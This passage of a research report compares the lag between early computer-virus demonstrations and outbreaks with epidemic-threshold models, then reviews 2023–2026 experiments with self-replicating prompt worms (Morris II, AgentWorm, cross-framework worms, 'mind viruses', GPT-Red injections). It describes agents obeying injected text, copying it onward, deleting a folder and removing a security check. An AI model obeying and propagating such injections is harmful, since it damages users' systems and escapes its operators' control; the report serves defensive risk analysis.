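| Stream | 2000 | The method gave little advantage in spreading |
| Donut | 2002 | Few .NET programs at first |
| Rugrat | May 2004 | Few hosts, and no way to reach another machine |
| Shruggle | 2004 | No hosts at first, and later no need for the method |
| RFID virus | March 2006 | Few databases with the right flaw |

These cases don't rule out a later outbreak. They are censored, meaning that only the minimum lag is known, and for most of them it is now over 20 years. Stream, Donut and Rugrat demonstrated new ways to infect a file, whereas the RFID virus demonstrated a new route between systems. In this respect, a prompt worm is more like the RFID virus.

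### Tom Duff's Unix virus

Tom Duff of Bell Labs wrote a 331-byte virus that copied itself into the unused space at the end of Unix programs. *Experience with Viruses on UNIX Systems* (Duff, 1989) describes three attempts to get it to spread, each more aggressive than the last.

On 22 May 1987 he put copies in the directories of 14 colleagues under the name a.out, hoping somebody would eventually type the name by mistake. Seven weeks later nobody had run one. On 11 July he infected a copy of echo, a common command, and left it in two directories that some users' machines searched first. Over the next two months people triggered it three times, and it infected four more files.

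On 10 September Duff moved to the busiest machine in his department and planted infected copies in 48 directories. The virus reached 11 more files that day and 25 the next. One of them was a newly compiled version of wc, a program that counts words, and the laboratory's automatic software distribution system sent it to 45 other machines. When he stopped the experiment on 18 September, he found 466 infected files on 46 systems. Only four of the 48 users had asked about the strange file, and they accepted answers such as "I'll tell you later."

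Duff attributed the wide, rapid spread largely to the distribution system. This helps explain why his first attempts were much slower than Cohen's. After talking with Cohen, Duff thought Cohen's attempts were faster mainly because Cohen chose programs that people ran often.

Duff found the virus harder to stop than to start. His clean-up program triggered an unrelated bug that crashed about 16 of the laboratory's 50 machines each time he ran it, and he ran it three times before suspecting that he was responsible. One infected machine belonged to two colleagues who were building a more secure version of Unix. They had apparently accepted the infected program but not the clean-up program, and in October they lost a night and a half of work to the virus before they realised what it was. Almost a year after the experiments, the virus reappeared, probably from backups.

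Read literally, this report's definitions make this a wild sighting, because Duff's colleagues had not agreed to take part. But it was not an outbreak in any useful sense. The virus stayed within one laboratory and spread mostly through a single shipment of software, which makes the case more like the runaway Xerox worm than like Brain.

The Staog virus for Linux, a free system modelled on Unix, appeared in 1996. Bliss, another Linux virus, reached some users early in 1997 but never became common. Bliss came a little under ten years after Duff's virus, counting from May 1987. Even in September 2002, the WildList had only two Linux entries, both under "Other": a virus with three reporters and a worm called Lion with one. Worms have spread widely on Linux through flaws in network software, but no virus infecting Linux programs seems to have caused an outbreak as large as Concept's.

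Duff's virus could not have spread to Linux, because it ran only on VAX processors. But his article also printed the complete text of a second virus, written in Unix's command language, that he expected to work on most versions of Unix. It escaped on his machine while he was preparing the article and infected about 140 files within an hour. So from 1989 anyone could have copied a working, portable Unix virus from a journal, yet it apparently never caused an outbreak. This is good evidence for Bassham and Polk's view that the habits of Unix users, who mostly exchanged source code, mattered more than the difficulty of writing a virus.

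### Seventeen years to a ransomware epidemic

Ransomware makes a victim's files unreadable and demands payment to restore them. An early example, the AIDS trojan, was mailed on floppy disks in December 1989. Victims were told to send money to a post office box in Panama. The program contained the key it used to scramble file names, so researchers could extract the key and undo the damage.

In May 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung presented a virus without this weakness. It carried the attacker's public key, which can lock data but not unlock it. The virus encrypted the victim's files with a new random key, encrypted that key with the public key, and erased the unencrypted copy. The victim had to send the encrypted key to the attacker, because only the attacker could unlock it. Someone who took the virus apart would find nothing that could unlock the files. Young and Yung had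 a working proof of concept on a Macintosh, and they also discussed extorting electronic money.

Criminals were using public-key encryption in a family of ransomware called Gpcode by 2006, about ten years after the demonstration. The first mass epidemic, CryptoLocker, began in September 2013, 17 years and four months after the demonstration. CryptoLocker was a trojan that arrived mainly by email and did not copy itself from victim to victim. The first mass outbreak of self-spreading ransomware was WannaCry in May 2017, 21 years after the demonstration.

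In a 2017 retrospective, Young and Yung described the intervening years as a period of neglect, when the security community failed to act on their warning. Neglect may explain why so many victims were unprepared, but it doesn't explain why criminals waited. If anything, an unprepared public should have made the attack more attractive. A more convincing explanation is that criminals lacked a practical way to get paid. An extortionist in 1996 had few ways to collect small sums from thousands of strangers without being traced, whereas CryptoLocker's operators could accept prepaid vouchers and Bitcoin, which had existed only since 2009.

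### Flaws that became worms within weeks

The shortest intervals come from worms that exploited a newly announced flaw in widely used software. BubbleBoy and Kak did this by email, using a flaw in Microsoft's software that the company had patched in August 1999. BubbleBoy, which its author sent to antivirus researchers that November, infected a computer when the user opened a message, without an attachment, as the Goodtimes hoax had warned. Kak was in the wild by about the end of December.

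BubbleBoy and Kak appeared around seven weeks apart. BubbleBoy is not on the September 2002 WildList, but Kak had been listed since February 2000, and 22 contributors were still reporting it. It is unknown whether Kak's author had studied BubbleBoy. The flaw was already public, so both authors could have started from the same announcement.

For worms that attacked computers directly over the network, the dates are clearer:

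| Worm | Flaw made public | Outbreak began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (second version) | 18 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 31 |
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 |
| Witty | 18 March 2004 | 19 March 2004 | 1 |
| Conficker | 23 October 2008 | 21 November 2008 | 29 |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 |

The median is 30 days. A patch was available before each outbreak, so the worms infected machines whose owners had not installed it. An earlier version of Code Red had appeared about a week before the one in the table, but it spread slowly because its random number generator started from the same point on every machine, so all the copies tried the same addresses in the same order. With that mistake corrected, the worm infected about 359,000 computers in under 14 hours.

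These intervals differ from the lags defined in this report because they start with a flaw rather than with the first demonstration of a kind of worm. Morris had already shown in 1988 that a worm could break into machines across the Internet. The table shows how fast a worm can follow a flaw, but the six worms are a selected group, since very few of the thousands of flaws announced in those years ever led to one.

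The link between demonstration and outbreak is much firmer for these worms than for Brain or Concept. David Litchfield, who discovered the flaw that Slammer used, showed working attack code at a conference in summer 2002 and later said that the worm's author had used it as a template. WannaCry used an attack that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked on 14 April 2017, 28 days before the outbreak.

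### The Warhol prediction

In August 2001, soon after Code Red, Nicholas Weaver of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a worm could infect nearly every vulnerable machine on the Internet in about 15 minutes. He called it a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark about fifteen minutes of fame. The worm would start with a prepared list of vulnerable machines to get past the slow early stage of its spread. Its copies would then divide up the remaining addresses so that they did not waste time on the same ones.

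Slammer confirmed the predicted speed 17 months later. It infected at least 75,000 machines, and reached about 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. But it used neither of Weaver's techniques. It picked addresses at random, and was fast because the whole worm fitted into a single small packet that it could send without waiting for a reply. Weaver was right about how fast a worm could spread across the network, but overestimated how much ingenuity an attacker would need. Because he had published a prediction backed by simulation, not a working worm, the 17 months measure the lag from idea to outbreak.

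### What the fast worms had ready

The people who wrote these worms had three advantages that the Alvi brothers lacked. Large numbers of hosts already ran the same software. A permanent network connected those hosts, so a worm did not have to wait for someone to carry a disk. The method of breaking in was also known, and often the code for it had been published, which left the writer to add a way of choosing new targets.

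Brain did have suitable hosts for a while. White, Kephart and Chess point out that most early PCs had no hard disk and started from a floppy, so Brain could then infect every other disk the user inserted. It lost that opportunity once people started their machines from hard disks. The companies IBM monitored encountered Brain only once between 1990 and 1995. Hard disks had nearly ended its spread, although the virus still worked as designed.

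Witty suggests that the number of potential hosts can be small if the other two conditions hold. It attacked only certain security products from one company and infected about 12,000 machines, most of them within 45 minutes. Cabir had far more potential hosts in 2004 but no comparable network for reaching them.

Attackers have become faster at using new flaws since then. The security company Mandiant put the average time from disclosure to first known exploitation at 63 days for 2018–19 and five days for 2023. VulnCheck, another security company, found that about 32 per cent of the exploited flaws newly recorded in the first half of 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were publicly disclosed, up from about 24 per cent in 2024.

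Both companies counted only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which leaves out the large majority. A single break-in was enough for a flaw to count, so the figures are comparable to the time until a first sighting in the wild, not the time until an outbreak. Most of these attacks involved no self-copying program.

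## Models of spread: why a working virus can wait for hosts

The Brain virus stopped spreading when people began starting their PCs from hard disks, although its code still worked. Models borrowed from the study of human epidemics explain how this can happen, and how a virus can work from the first day but spread only years later, when enough suitable hosts exist.

### The epidemic threshold

A virus's reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections each infection causes in a particular population at a particular time. When R is below one, a single introduced copy leads on average to 1/(1 − R) infections, counting the first, before the chain dies out. That is two infections at 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99, so a virus just below the threshold of one can produce clusters that look like an outbreak to the people affected. Above the threshold, a chain can still die out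 early by chance, but if it survives the first few steps it usually grows until it runs short of hosts.

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied this reasoning to computer viruses in papers published in 1991 and 1993. As White, Kephart and Chess summarise the models, a machine is either infected or not. Each day, an infected machine has some chance of infecting another (the virus's birth rate) and some chance of having its owner find and remove the virus (the death rate). A cleaned machine can catch the virus again. The reproduction number is the birth rate divided by the death rate.

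Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (2008), give the 1991 model as a single equation:

change in I per day = βkI(1 − I/N) − δI

Here I is the number of infected machines out of N, k is the average number of machines each one shares software with, β is the daily chance of infection along one such link, and δ is the daily chance of a cure. While infections are rare, they increase only if βk is greater than δ. Suppose β is 1 per cent and δ is 5 per cent (both numbers are invented). If people swap disks with three others, the reproduction number (βk/δ) is 0.6 and the virus dies out. If they swap with ten, the same virus has a reproduction number of 2, and the equation predicts that infections level off at half of all machines.

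### What IBM's incidents showed

Viruses were below the threshold in the companies that IBM monitored. Kephart and White report that incidents infected an average of 3.4 PCs while the companies were introducing antivirus measures, and 1.6 in 1991, when the measures were in place. If every incident began with one infected PC, these averages imply reproduction numbers of about 0.7 and 0.4. Both estimates are a little low, because IBM also counted incidents in which staff caught an infected disk before it reached any PC. The viruses Stoned and Joshi were becoming more common outside these companies, so they must have been above the threshold there.

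*Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* suggests one reason for the difference. When somebody at a well-protected company found an infected machine, staff also checked the machines around it and removed infections that nobody had noticed yet.

Viruses also spread more slowly than some people had predicted. Another researcher, Tippett, had argued that every virus would multiply exponentially until it had infected about a fifth of all computers. Kephart and White found that a straight line fitted the growth of the common viruses at least as well. They also showed that an exponential curve fitted to total incidents in the first three quarters of 1990 implied a ninefold increase by the end of 1991, while the actual increase was 2.5-fold. They attributed the slow growth to people mostly swapping software within the same small circles. Once a virus has infected most of a circle, most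 further copies reach machines that already have it.

White, Kephart and Chess concluded that changes in computers had done more than antivirus software to make viruses common or rare. Stoned could copy itself only to a disk in a PC's first floppy drive, and it had started on 5.25-inch disks, so the switch to 3.5-inch drives lowered its birth rate and it declined. Jerusalem, which infected program files, declined because Windows raised its death rate. Windows often would not start on a machine with such a virus in memory, so the owner had to repair the machine whether or not they suspected a virus. Antivirus software is a poor explanation for either decline, because it had long detected all the common viruses, and viruses that infected the start-up sections of disks were still increasing as a group.

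In 1994 the IBM researchers predicted that this group would keep growing and that file viruses would keep declining. Both happened over the following year, which is better evidence for their view than an after-the-fact explanation would be. But the method worked only for kinds of virus that already existed. In September 1995 they expected the next changes to come from new operating systems and networks. Six months later the most commonly reported virus was Concept, which infected documents.

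Their data also include the Form virus, which had plenty of hosts and still took years to become common. IBM first recorded it in the second quarter of 1990. More than a year passed before it began to rise noticeably, and it levelled off only towards the end of 1994. Some of the lag between a first sighting and an outbreak may therefore be ordinary slow growth, at least for viruses that travel on disks.

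### Networks with a few very busy members

The IBM equation assumes that every machine has roughly the same number of contacts. In many real networks, most members have a few contacts and a small number have thousands. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001) that the threshold can vanish on such networks.

In a scale-free network, the share of members with k links falls as a power of k, so members with enormous numbers of links are rare but exist. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated scale-free networks of up to 8.5 million machines with an average of six links each. If every machine had exactly six links, a virus would die out unless its spreading rate (the infection rate along a link divided by the cure rate) was above one sixth. They found no such limit on the scale-free networks. A virus could persist at any spreading rate if the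 network was large enough, because the most connected machines soon caught it again after each cure and passed it to many others.

But a virus can persist without being common. According to their approximate formula, the infected share of machines in these networks is 2e^(−1/(3λ)), where λ is the spreading rate. That is about 7 per cent for a rate of 0.1, a quarter of one per cent for 0.05, and three machines in 100,000 for 0.03.

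They thought this solved a puzzle in Virus Bulletin's reports on 814 viruses between February 1996 and March 2000. Many of the viruses disappeared within two months. Those that survived stayed rare but typically lasted about 14 months for macro viruses and seven for file viruses, even though antivirus companies usually had a remedy within days or weeks. On an even network, a virus stays at a low, steady level only if its reproduction number is just above one, which is unlikely to be true of every virus. But swapping within small circles also slows growth, and checking neighbouring machines keeps infections rare, so the reports don't establish that uneven networks were the cause.

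These results also depend on strong assumptions. The threshold vanishes completely only if the network is effectively unlimited in size, and a virus can persist for long only if cleaned machines can be reinfected. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that the usual threshold returns if members with very many contacts are rare enough. According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, scale-free networks behave like networks with evenly spread links when the share of members with k links falls faster than 1/k⁴.

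Chakrabarti and colleagues object that the method treats all networks with the same distribution of links as alike, and that its predictions are inaccurate for many networks. The threshold they derive for any network is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of its table of links. This eigenvalue measures how quickly the number of routes through the network grows as the routes get longer. If a hub exchanges messages with 10,000 people who have no other contacts, the average number of links is about two, so the IBM model puts the threshold at a spreading rate of 0.5. The formula for uneven networks, which divides the average number of links by the average of the squared number of links, gives 0.0002. The eigenvalue formula gives 0.01. In this example the hub lets a virus persist at a far lower spreading rate than the IBM model predicts, but a threshold remains.

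### Phone worms and market share

Wang, González and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses*, used a phone company's anonymised billing records to simulate worms like Cabir and CommWarrior. The records listed who had contacted whom, and which mast was nearest each time a customer used the phone. For each customer's address book, the researchers used everyone the customer had been in touch with during one month. In the simulation, a Bluetooth worm could infect suitable phones within ten metres, and a message worm sent itself to the whole address book two minutes after it arrived.

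The Bluetooth worm eventually reached every suitable phone, because people move around and pass near one another. Its speed depended on the share of phones that ran the operating system it was written for. At 1 per cent, it needed several months, but at 30 per cent it infected 85 per cent of suitable phones in a few hours.

The message worm finished spreading within hours at any market share, but at low shares it reached hardly anyone. It could pass only between two people who were in contact and whose phones ran the same operating system. When few phones run a system, its users form small, separate groups in the network of contacts, and a worm released in one group can't reach the others. These groups merged into one large group only when the system's share of all phones passed about 9.5 per cent. In 2009 Symbian, the most common smartphone system, ran on about 3 per cent of all phones.

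CommWarrior used both Bluetooth and messages, but having both routes made little difference below the threshold. At a 1 per cent share, a simulated worm with both routes spread almost entirely by Bluetooth, and therefore slowly. Above the threshold, it spread about three times as fast as a worm that used only messages.

Wang and colleagues concluded that these islands were the main reason there had been no major outbreak, since effective phone worms already existed. This explanation is probably right but incomplete. In their model, a message worm infected every suitable phone it reached, whereas the owner of a real phone had to accept CommWarrior. If half of owners accepted, the threshold for a system's share of all phones would roughly double, to 19 per cent, and if one in ten did, it would be about 95 per cent. The 9.5 per cent figure is therefore best read as a minimum.

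The 2009 research also predicted that worms would become a serious threat once one operating system's market share passed the threshold. *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) reported that nobody had yet noticed a real outbreak, although Android by then ran on more than a tenth of the world's phones. The survey mostly summarised the 2009 research, so its report is not a careful check of the prediction. If the report is correct, a large enough market share was necessary for an outbreak but not sufficient.

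### A worked example

The market-share effect is easiest to calculate on a random network, where any two phones are equally likely to be in contact. Suppose each phone has k contacts on average, and a share m of all phones run the system the worm needs. A newly infected phone has, on average, k contacts besides the sender, and mk of them are suitable. If every suitable phone accepts the worm, mk is the reproduction number, so large-scale spread needs mk to be above one.

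If each phone has ten contacts and 5 per cent of phones are vulnerable, a phone has on average mk = 0.5 vulnerable contacts. Each release then infects two phones on average, including the first, regardless of how many phones exist. If 15 per cent are vulnerable, mk is 1.5 and about 58 per cent of the vulnerable phones belong to one connected group. That fraction, S, satisfies S = 1 − e^(−mkS), because a vulnerable phone is outside the group only if none of its vulnerable contacts is in it.

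| Share of phones running the system | Reproduction number (k = 10) | Share of vulnerable phones in the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | Almost none |
| 10% | 1.0 | Almost none |
| 11% | 1.1 | 18% |
| 15% | 1.5 | 58% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 80% |
| 30% | 3.0 | 94% |

When market share rises from 10 to 15 per cent, the worm goes from reaching almost none of the vulnerable phones to reaching more than half of them. The example's threshold of 10 per cent is close to the 9.5 per cent that Wang and colleagues found, but only because the example uses ten contacts. With 20 contacts, the threshold would be 5 per cent.

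### The same calculation for a prompt worm

For a prompt worm, the reproduction number is the product of three quantities:

agents reached per infection × chance that each reads the text × chance that it obeys and copies the text

Suppose that an infected email assistant sends the worm's text to 40 other agents before somebody cleans the assistant, and that half of those agents read it. All the numbers in this example are invented. If 4 per cent of those readers obey the text and pass it on, the reproduction number is 40 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.8, and the average chain ends after five infections. If 6 per cent do, the reproduction number is 1.2, and the worm can keep spreading. A laboratory test on 100 agents could easily fail to distinguish 4 per cent from 6 per cent.

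The same sensitivity helps defenders. A model update that reduced obedience from 6 per cent to 4 would end the outbreak without making any agent immune. Email providers could get the same result by filtering out a third of the messages.

Laboratory experiments mostly measure how often agents obey a worm's instructions. The number of agents the worm reaches depends on how people deploy them, and a high rate of obedience doesn't lead to an outbreak if few agents can send messages to others. The worm also reaches more agents when those it infects store its text, because they may go on sending it for weeks.

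Multiplying averages can also give the wrong result. Suppose that half of all agents run a model that follows the text's instructions 8 per cent of the time and the other half run one that never does. The average is 4 per cent, which gives a reproduction number of 0.8, as before, if agents write to one another at random. But if companies buy one model for all their staff, and nine in ten messages go to an agent with the same model, the reproduction number among the vulnerable agents is 20 × 0.9 × 0.08, or about 1.4. An agent that handles mail for thousands of people could raise it further, as the hub did in the earlier example.

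The speed of an outbreak depends on both the reproduction number and how long each step of infection takes. With a reproduction number of 1.2, a worm needs about 38 steps to go from one new infection per step to a thousand. That takes less than two days if agents check their mail every hour, and more than five weeks if they check it once a day.

### What this means for the lag

If a virus is waiting for hosts, its lag depends on how early the researcher demonstrated it. In the example of phones with ten contacts, if the system's market share doubles every year, a worm demonstrated at a 1 per cent share waits about three years and four months for the threshold, while the same worm demonstrated at 8 per cent waits about four months. Neither figure reflects how difficult the worm was to write or how quickly criminals learn. A forecaster who applied the longer lag to a technology that was already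 widespread would expect far too much warning.

For prompt worms, the number of agents that can read and send messages, and how often they obey a stranger's text, would therefore be more useful to track than the years since Morris II. Agents may already have crossed the threshold without anyone noticing, because nothing visible happens until somebody releases a worm.

The models don't include that person. They start with an infected machine and calculate what follows, so at most they can give the earliest date an outbreak was possible.

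These models also usually follow a single release, although virus writers can try again. Repeated releases achieve little below the threshold. At a reproduction number of 0.8, ten releases cause about 50 infections in all. At 1.2, if new infections occur at random, a single release has roughly a 31 per cent chance of taking off, and the chance that at least one of ten does is 98 per cent. Writers also learn from failures, as the person who removed Cabir's one-phone limit did, so the reproduction number can rise between attempts while the hosts stay the same.

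Defenders change it in the other direction, because people look harder for a virus once they have heard of it, while the basic equation keeps the cure rate constant. White, Kephart and Chess noted that the network worms they knew of were large and fast but seldom came back after people removed them and improved their defences, whereas disk viruses circulated for years. The equation therefore probably overstates how long a conspicuous prompt worm would last, and is a better guide to one that does nothing its victims would notice.

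## Laboratory experiments with prompt worms, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, Kai Greshake and colleagues built a mock AI email assistant and got it to forward a hostile instruction to its owner's contacts. Three years later, another group did something similar with agent software that had tens of thousands of active installations. Such experiments mainly measure how often an agent obeys and copies a worm's text, not how many other agents the worm would reach outside the laboratory.

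### Mock-ups and simulations, 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for an attack that arrives in material an AI system reads, not from its user. Their mock assistant ran on an OpenAI model and could read mail, look up contacts and send messages. As an example, they showed a single copying step in which the assistant forwarded the malicious prompt, but they gave no success rate. They argued that assistants reading the forwarded messages could repeat the step, but they did not test this.

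*Agent Smith*, by Xiangming Gu and colleagues, did demonstrate a chain of infections a year later, though only in simulation. Up to a million agents, all using the open model LLaVA-1.5, chatted in random pairs, and each kept an album of images it had received. The researchers used their access to the model's internals to make tiny alterations to an image, then planted it in the simulation. An agent that picked this image for a conversation produced harmful text, and its partner stored the image. After about 30 rounds, the image had infected nearly all the agents. The conditions were very favourable to spread, since every agent ran the same model, talked to another agent in every round and routinely exchanged images.

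Morris II followed in March 2024. Schneier's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* reproduces the paper's abstract, which describes Morris II as the first worm designed to target connected generative AI applications. Its hosts were test email assistants that looked up old messages when drafting a reply. If an assistant retrieved a poisoned message, the model repeated the hostile text in its reply, which the recipient's assistant then stored. According to IBM, the researchers tested the worm on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and LLaVA. The worm has no single success rate because the result depended on whether the assistant retrieved the poisoned message.

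Zhang and colleagues describe Morris II as a single-hop attack that ends once the assistant stops retrieving the poisoned message. They were presenting a rival worm, AgentWorm, so they had some reason to stress the limits of earlier ones. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that when worms spread through stored messages and images, the memory keeps whatever arrives word for word, so the software does much of the copying and no agent has to be persuaded of anything. This assumption is fairly realistic, since ordinary mailboxes also keep what they receive. But a change to the software could then stop such a worm even if the model remained just as easy to manipulate.

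In October 2024 Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari published *Prompt Infection*, which tested teams of agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o. A malicious prompt entered through something the first agent read, then passed from agent to agent until it reached one with the tool it needed. Self-replicating prompts generally succeeded more often than non-replicating ones. Once compromised, GPT-4o carried out the instructions more reliably than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the more capable model was not simply safer. Lee and Tiwari also simulated conversations among a few dozen agents, in which infections rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off.

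The success rates from these years are now of little use for judging how often an agent would obey injected instructions. The models are several generations old, and AI companies have since trained newer ones against injections, which can quickly change the results. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that one trick fooled OpenAI's GPT-5.1 more than 95 per cent of the time but worked less than a tenth of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against such attacks. The other change since 2024 favours the attacker. Greshake and the Morris II researchers had to build their own assistants, but by 2026 widely used software could read messages from strangers, keep files and write to other agents.

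### AgentWorm on real agent software

OpenClaw is a free personal agent that people run on their own machines. It can run commands, manage files and use more than 50 messaging services. It had over 40,000 active copies in April 2026, according to the project's telemetry. Zhang and colleagues tested AgentWorm on an isolated network, using an unmodified copy of OpenClaw with default settings. The attacker had no access to the victim's computer or passwords and could only do what any outsider could, such as post in a shared channel or publish an add-on.

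The researchers tested three routes of infection. An infected agent could point others to a web page, recommend a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace, or send the worm's text directly. They combined each route with three kinds of harmful task and five language models, in 2,250 trials. If they divided the trials evenly, each combination had 50.

AgentWorm succeeded in 63 per cent of trials overall and in 82 per cent of those that used the malicious add-on. With equal numbers of trials per route, the other two routes must have averaged about 54 per cent. Some models blocked harmful commands at execution, but none reliably recognised the add-on as a threat.

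The worm spread over as many as five hops without further help from the attacker. Chains weakened mostly because models reworded the text as they passed it on, until it no longer worked. The web page and the add-on avoid this problem because each victim fetches the same original, but whoever runs the website or marketplace can delete that original and stop new infections. Phone companies were in a similar position when they scanned multimedia messages for CommWarrior. A worm that agents copy as text has no central original to delete.

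A success rate of 63 per cent would put the worm well above the epidemic threshold if each infected agent met at least two new agents under the same conditions (2 × 0.63 = 1.26). But in the experiment, the target was certain to receive the worm, and an infected agent could follow up if the target did not comply at first, so the 63 per cent is not the chance that an agent will obey a single message it comes across. Outside the laboratory, many agents would never see the message, and some owners would notice the conversation.

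Zhang and colleagues adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, which was developed independently, and reported similar infection rates. They also found that OpenClaw's own sandbox, which limits what an agent can do to the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely. Almost none of the public configurations they examined used the effective controls.

### Passing between different agent programs

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (May 2026), Zha and Wang studied the problems of rewording and of moving between programs. They tested three open-source agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools and files, and withheld the frameworks' names while the developers worked on fixes. A worm made three successive hops across different frameworks without being adapted to each one and without any human action after the first message.

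Software searched the frameworks' source code for files that an agent could write and would later read back into its model. It found 31, of which the frameworks presented 26 to the model as part of the user's request and five as background instructions. Models obeyed hostile text more often when it appeared in the user's request, presumably because they treated it as a task to perform immediately. To find texts that would survive rewording, Zha and Wang had one model propose them, a second summarise or paraphrase them as a real agent might, and a third judge whether the result would still work.

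The researchers conclude that reading can be more dangerous than writing for an AI agent, which reverses the usual assumption in computer security. A hostile sentence in a file does nothing until the agent reads it, and then it may influence every later decision. Their proposed defence tracks text from untrusted sources, blocks it from returning to the model through stored files, and limits what the agent may do after reading any. They give a proof that this prevents worms that persist in files, but it would not rule out a worm that spreads when an email assistant forwards a message once and stores nothing.

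The paper rates compliance only as "High" or "Lower", so readers can't estimate a reproduction number from it. Its chain across frameworks is the result that matters most for the question of timing. Phone worms stayed small partly because a Symbian worm couldn't infect any other system. If a prompt worm can use any agent that understands its text, the market share of a single agent program will matter less than Symbian's did. The three-hop chain shows that a prompt worm can cross between frameworks, but not that this happens often.

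### *Mind Viruses*

In August 2026 Papadopoulos and colleagues, a group of Anthropic fellows and staff, published a study of mind viruses, ideas that spread because agents adopt them and try to convince others. A mind virus differs somewhat from the other worms here because it need not pass on exact wording and it works by open persuasion instead of a command slipped into an email. It still fits the definition of a prompt worm if a paraphrase counts as a copy.

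In the main experiment, six coding agents shared a software project, a set of files and a private messaging tool, and each ran for 30 turns. The researchers gave one agent standing instructions to hold and spread a belief, and allowed it only to send messages. Another model had refined these instructions over many generations by altering them and keeping the versions that spread best. At the end, each agent had a last chance to write in its memory file before losing the rest of its context. A model then scored the file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, which meant that the agent itself was clearly advocating the belief, counted as an infection.

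Two of the four beliefs, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were benign. The other two, the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans, were harmful and spread less well. DeepSeek V3.2, a Qwen 3.5 model and Gemini 3 Flash were susceptible to AI supremacy, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were immune in these tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 was not immune to all mind viruses, however, as a team of its agents took up the whale virus and started a project to preserve whale sounds.

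Harmful worms may still spread if the model can't recognize the harm. The harmful mind viruses had explicit aims, which made them easy to reject for a model trained to refuse such aims. AgentWorm's tasks were also harmful, but Zhang and colleagues worded them like routine maintenance, and the tasks succeeded in most trials. The whale result also suggests that a worm with harmless content might spread furthest. That would fit the historical record, since Elk Cloner displayed a poem and the first Ikee worm changed a phone's background picture.

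The layout of the network strongly affected infection rates. In one version, the first agent could write to all five others, so a high infection rate did not require any of them to infect anyone else. In a stricter version, the first agent could write to only one other, which then had to pass the belief to the rest. Infection rates were low in this version because the viruses usually failed at the second step, though they succeeded in some trials. The stricter version is the better guide to whether an outbreak could sustain itself, but it may somewhat understate how well such viruses can spread, because the researchers had bred them in the easier layout.

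A brief warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune. Agents with no task or identity of their own were more susceptible. Papadopoulos and colleagues also built chains of agents that met briefly and then lost their context, so a virus could survive only by saving itself in files. Mind viruses could spread there too. They judge the risk to be "real but currently limited", since the viruses were fairly resource-intensive to make and often failed when the model or the set-up changed.

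A company that runs thousands of agents could add such a warning to all of them in a day, but some companies might not. Patches were available before Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry, yet enough machines remained unpatched for each worm to cause an outbreak. An attacker could also breed new versions of the worm against agents that carry the warning.

### OpenAI's examples

OpenAI's post of 25 September 2026, "Self-replicating prompt injections exist", came out of the training of GPT-5.6. According to CBINEWS, the company was using GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, and added the goal of making the target repeat the injection where others could read it. GPT-Red therefore did not come up with the self-copying on its own.

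Besides the email that spread through a Spanish reply, the post described attacks through files, code comments and the workplace messaging service Slack. Cross says that in one case an agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack into a file, and that in another an agent removed a security check from the script that builds a program. The Slack attack led an agent through a series of apparently relevant messages until the agent was working for the attacker and reposted the injection.

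The vulnerable models in the email and file cases were internal research versions based on GPT-5.4-mini. The Slack case used GPT-5.5, so it is harder to dismiss as a weakness of small or experimental models. Neither report gives a success rate. The reported examples show only one agent copying the text in a simulation, so they are weaker evidence of sustained spread than AgentWorm's five hops.

However, injections found in simulation can work on live systems. Help Net Security describes a test in which GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine and then attacked a real one, run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of one item, list an expensive item for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. The injection did not copy itself, but the agent made the same kind of mistake.

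OpenAI expects models exposed to self-copying injections in training to resist them better. CBINEWS raises the possibility that this training instead teaches models to copy an injection without people noticing, but offers no evidence that this has happened.

### How well do newer models resist?

The most detailed figures for recent models concern ordinary prompt injections. In a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in only a small share. GPT-Red could break nearly every model up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol is its most robust model yet against prompt injection, and that it had a sixth as many failures as the company's best model of four months earlier on OpenAI's hardest test of direct attacks.

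GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which come from the user. But a prompt worm normally arrives indirectly, in an email, file or web page. For indirect attacks, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average attack success rates, as of an update on 3 August, of 3.77 per cent for Sol, 3.32 per cent for the related model Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna, another related model. Sol's rate is about 75 times its rate for direct attacks.

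| If this share of readers obeys and copies | Readers needed per infected agent for a reproduction number of one |
|---|---|
| 0.05% (Sol, direct attacks) | 2,000 |
| 2.94% (Luna, indirect attacks) | 34 |
| 3.77% (Sol, indirect attacks) | 27 |
| 63% (AgentWorm, all trials) | 1.6 |

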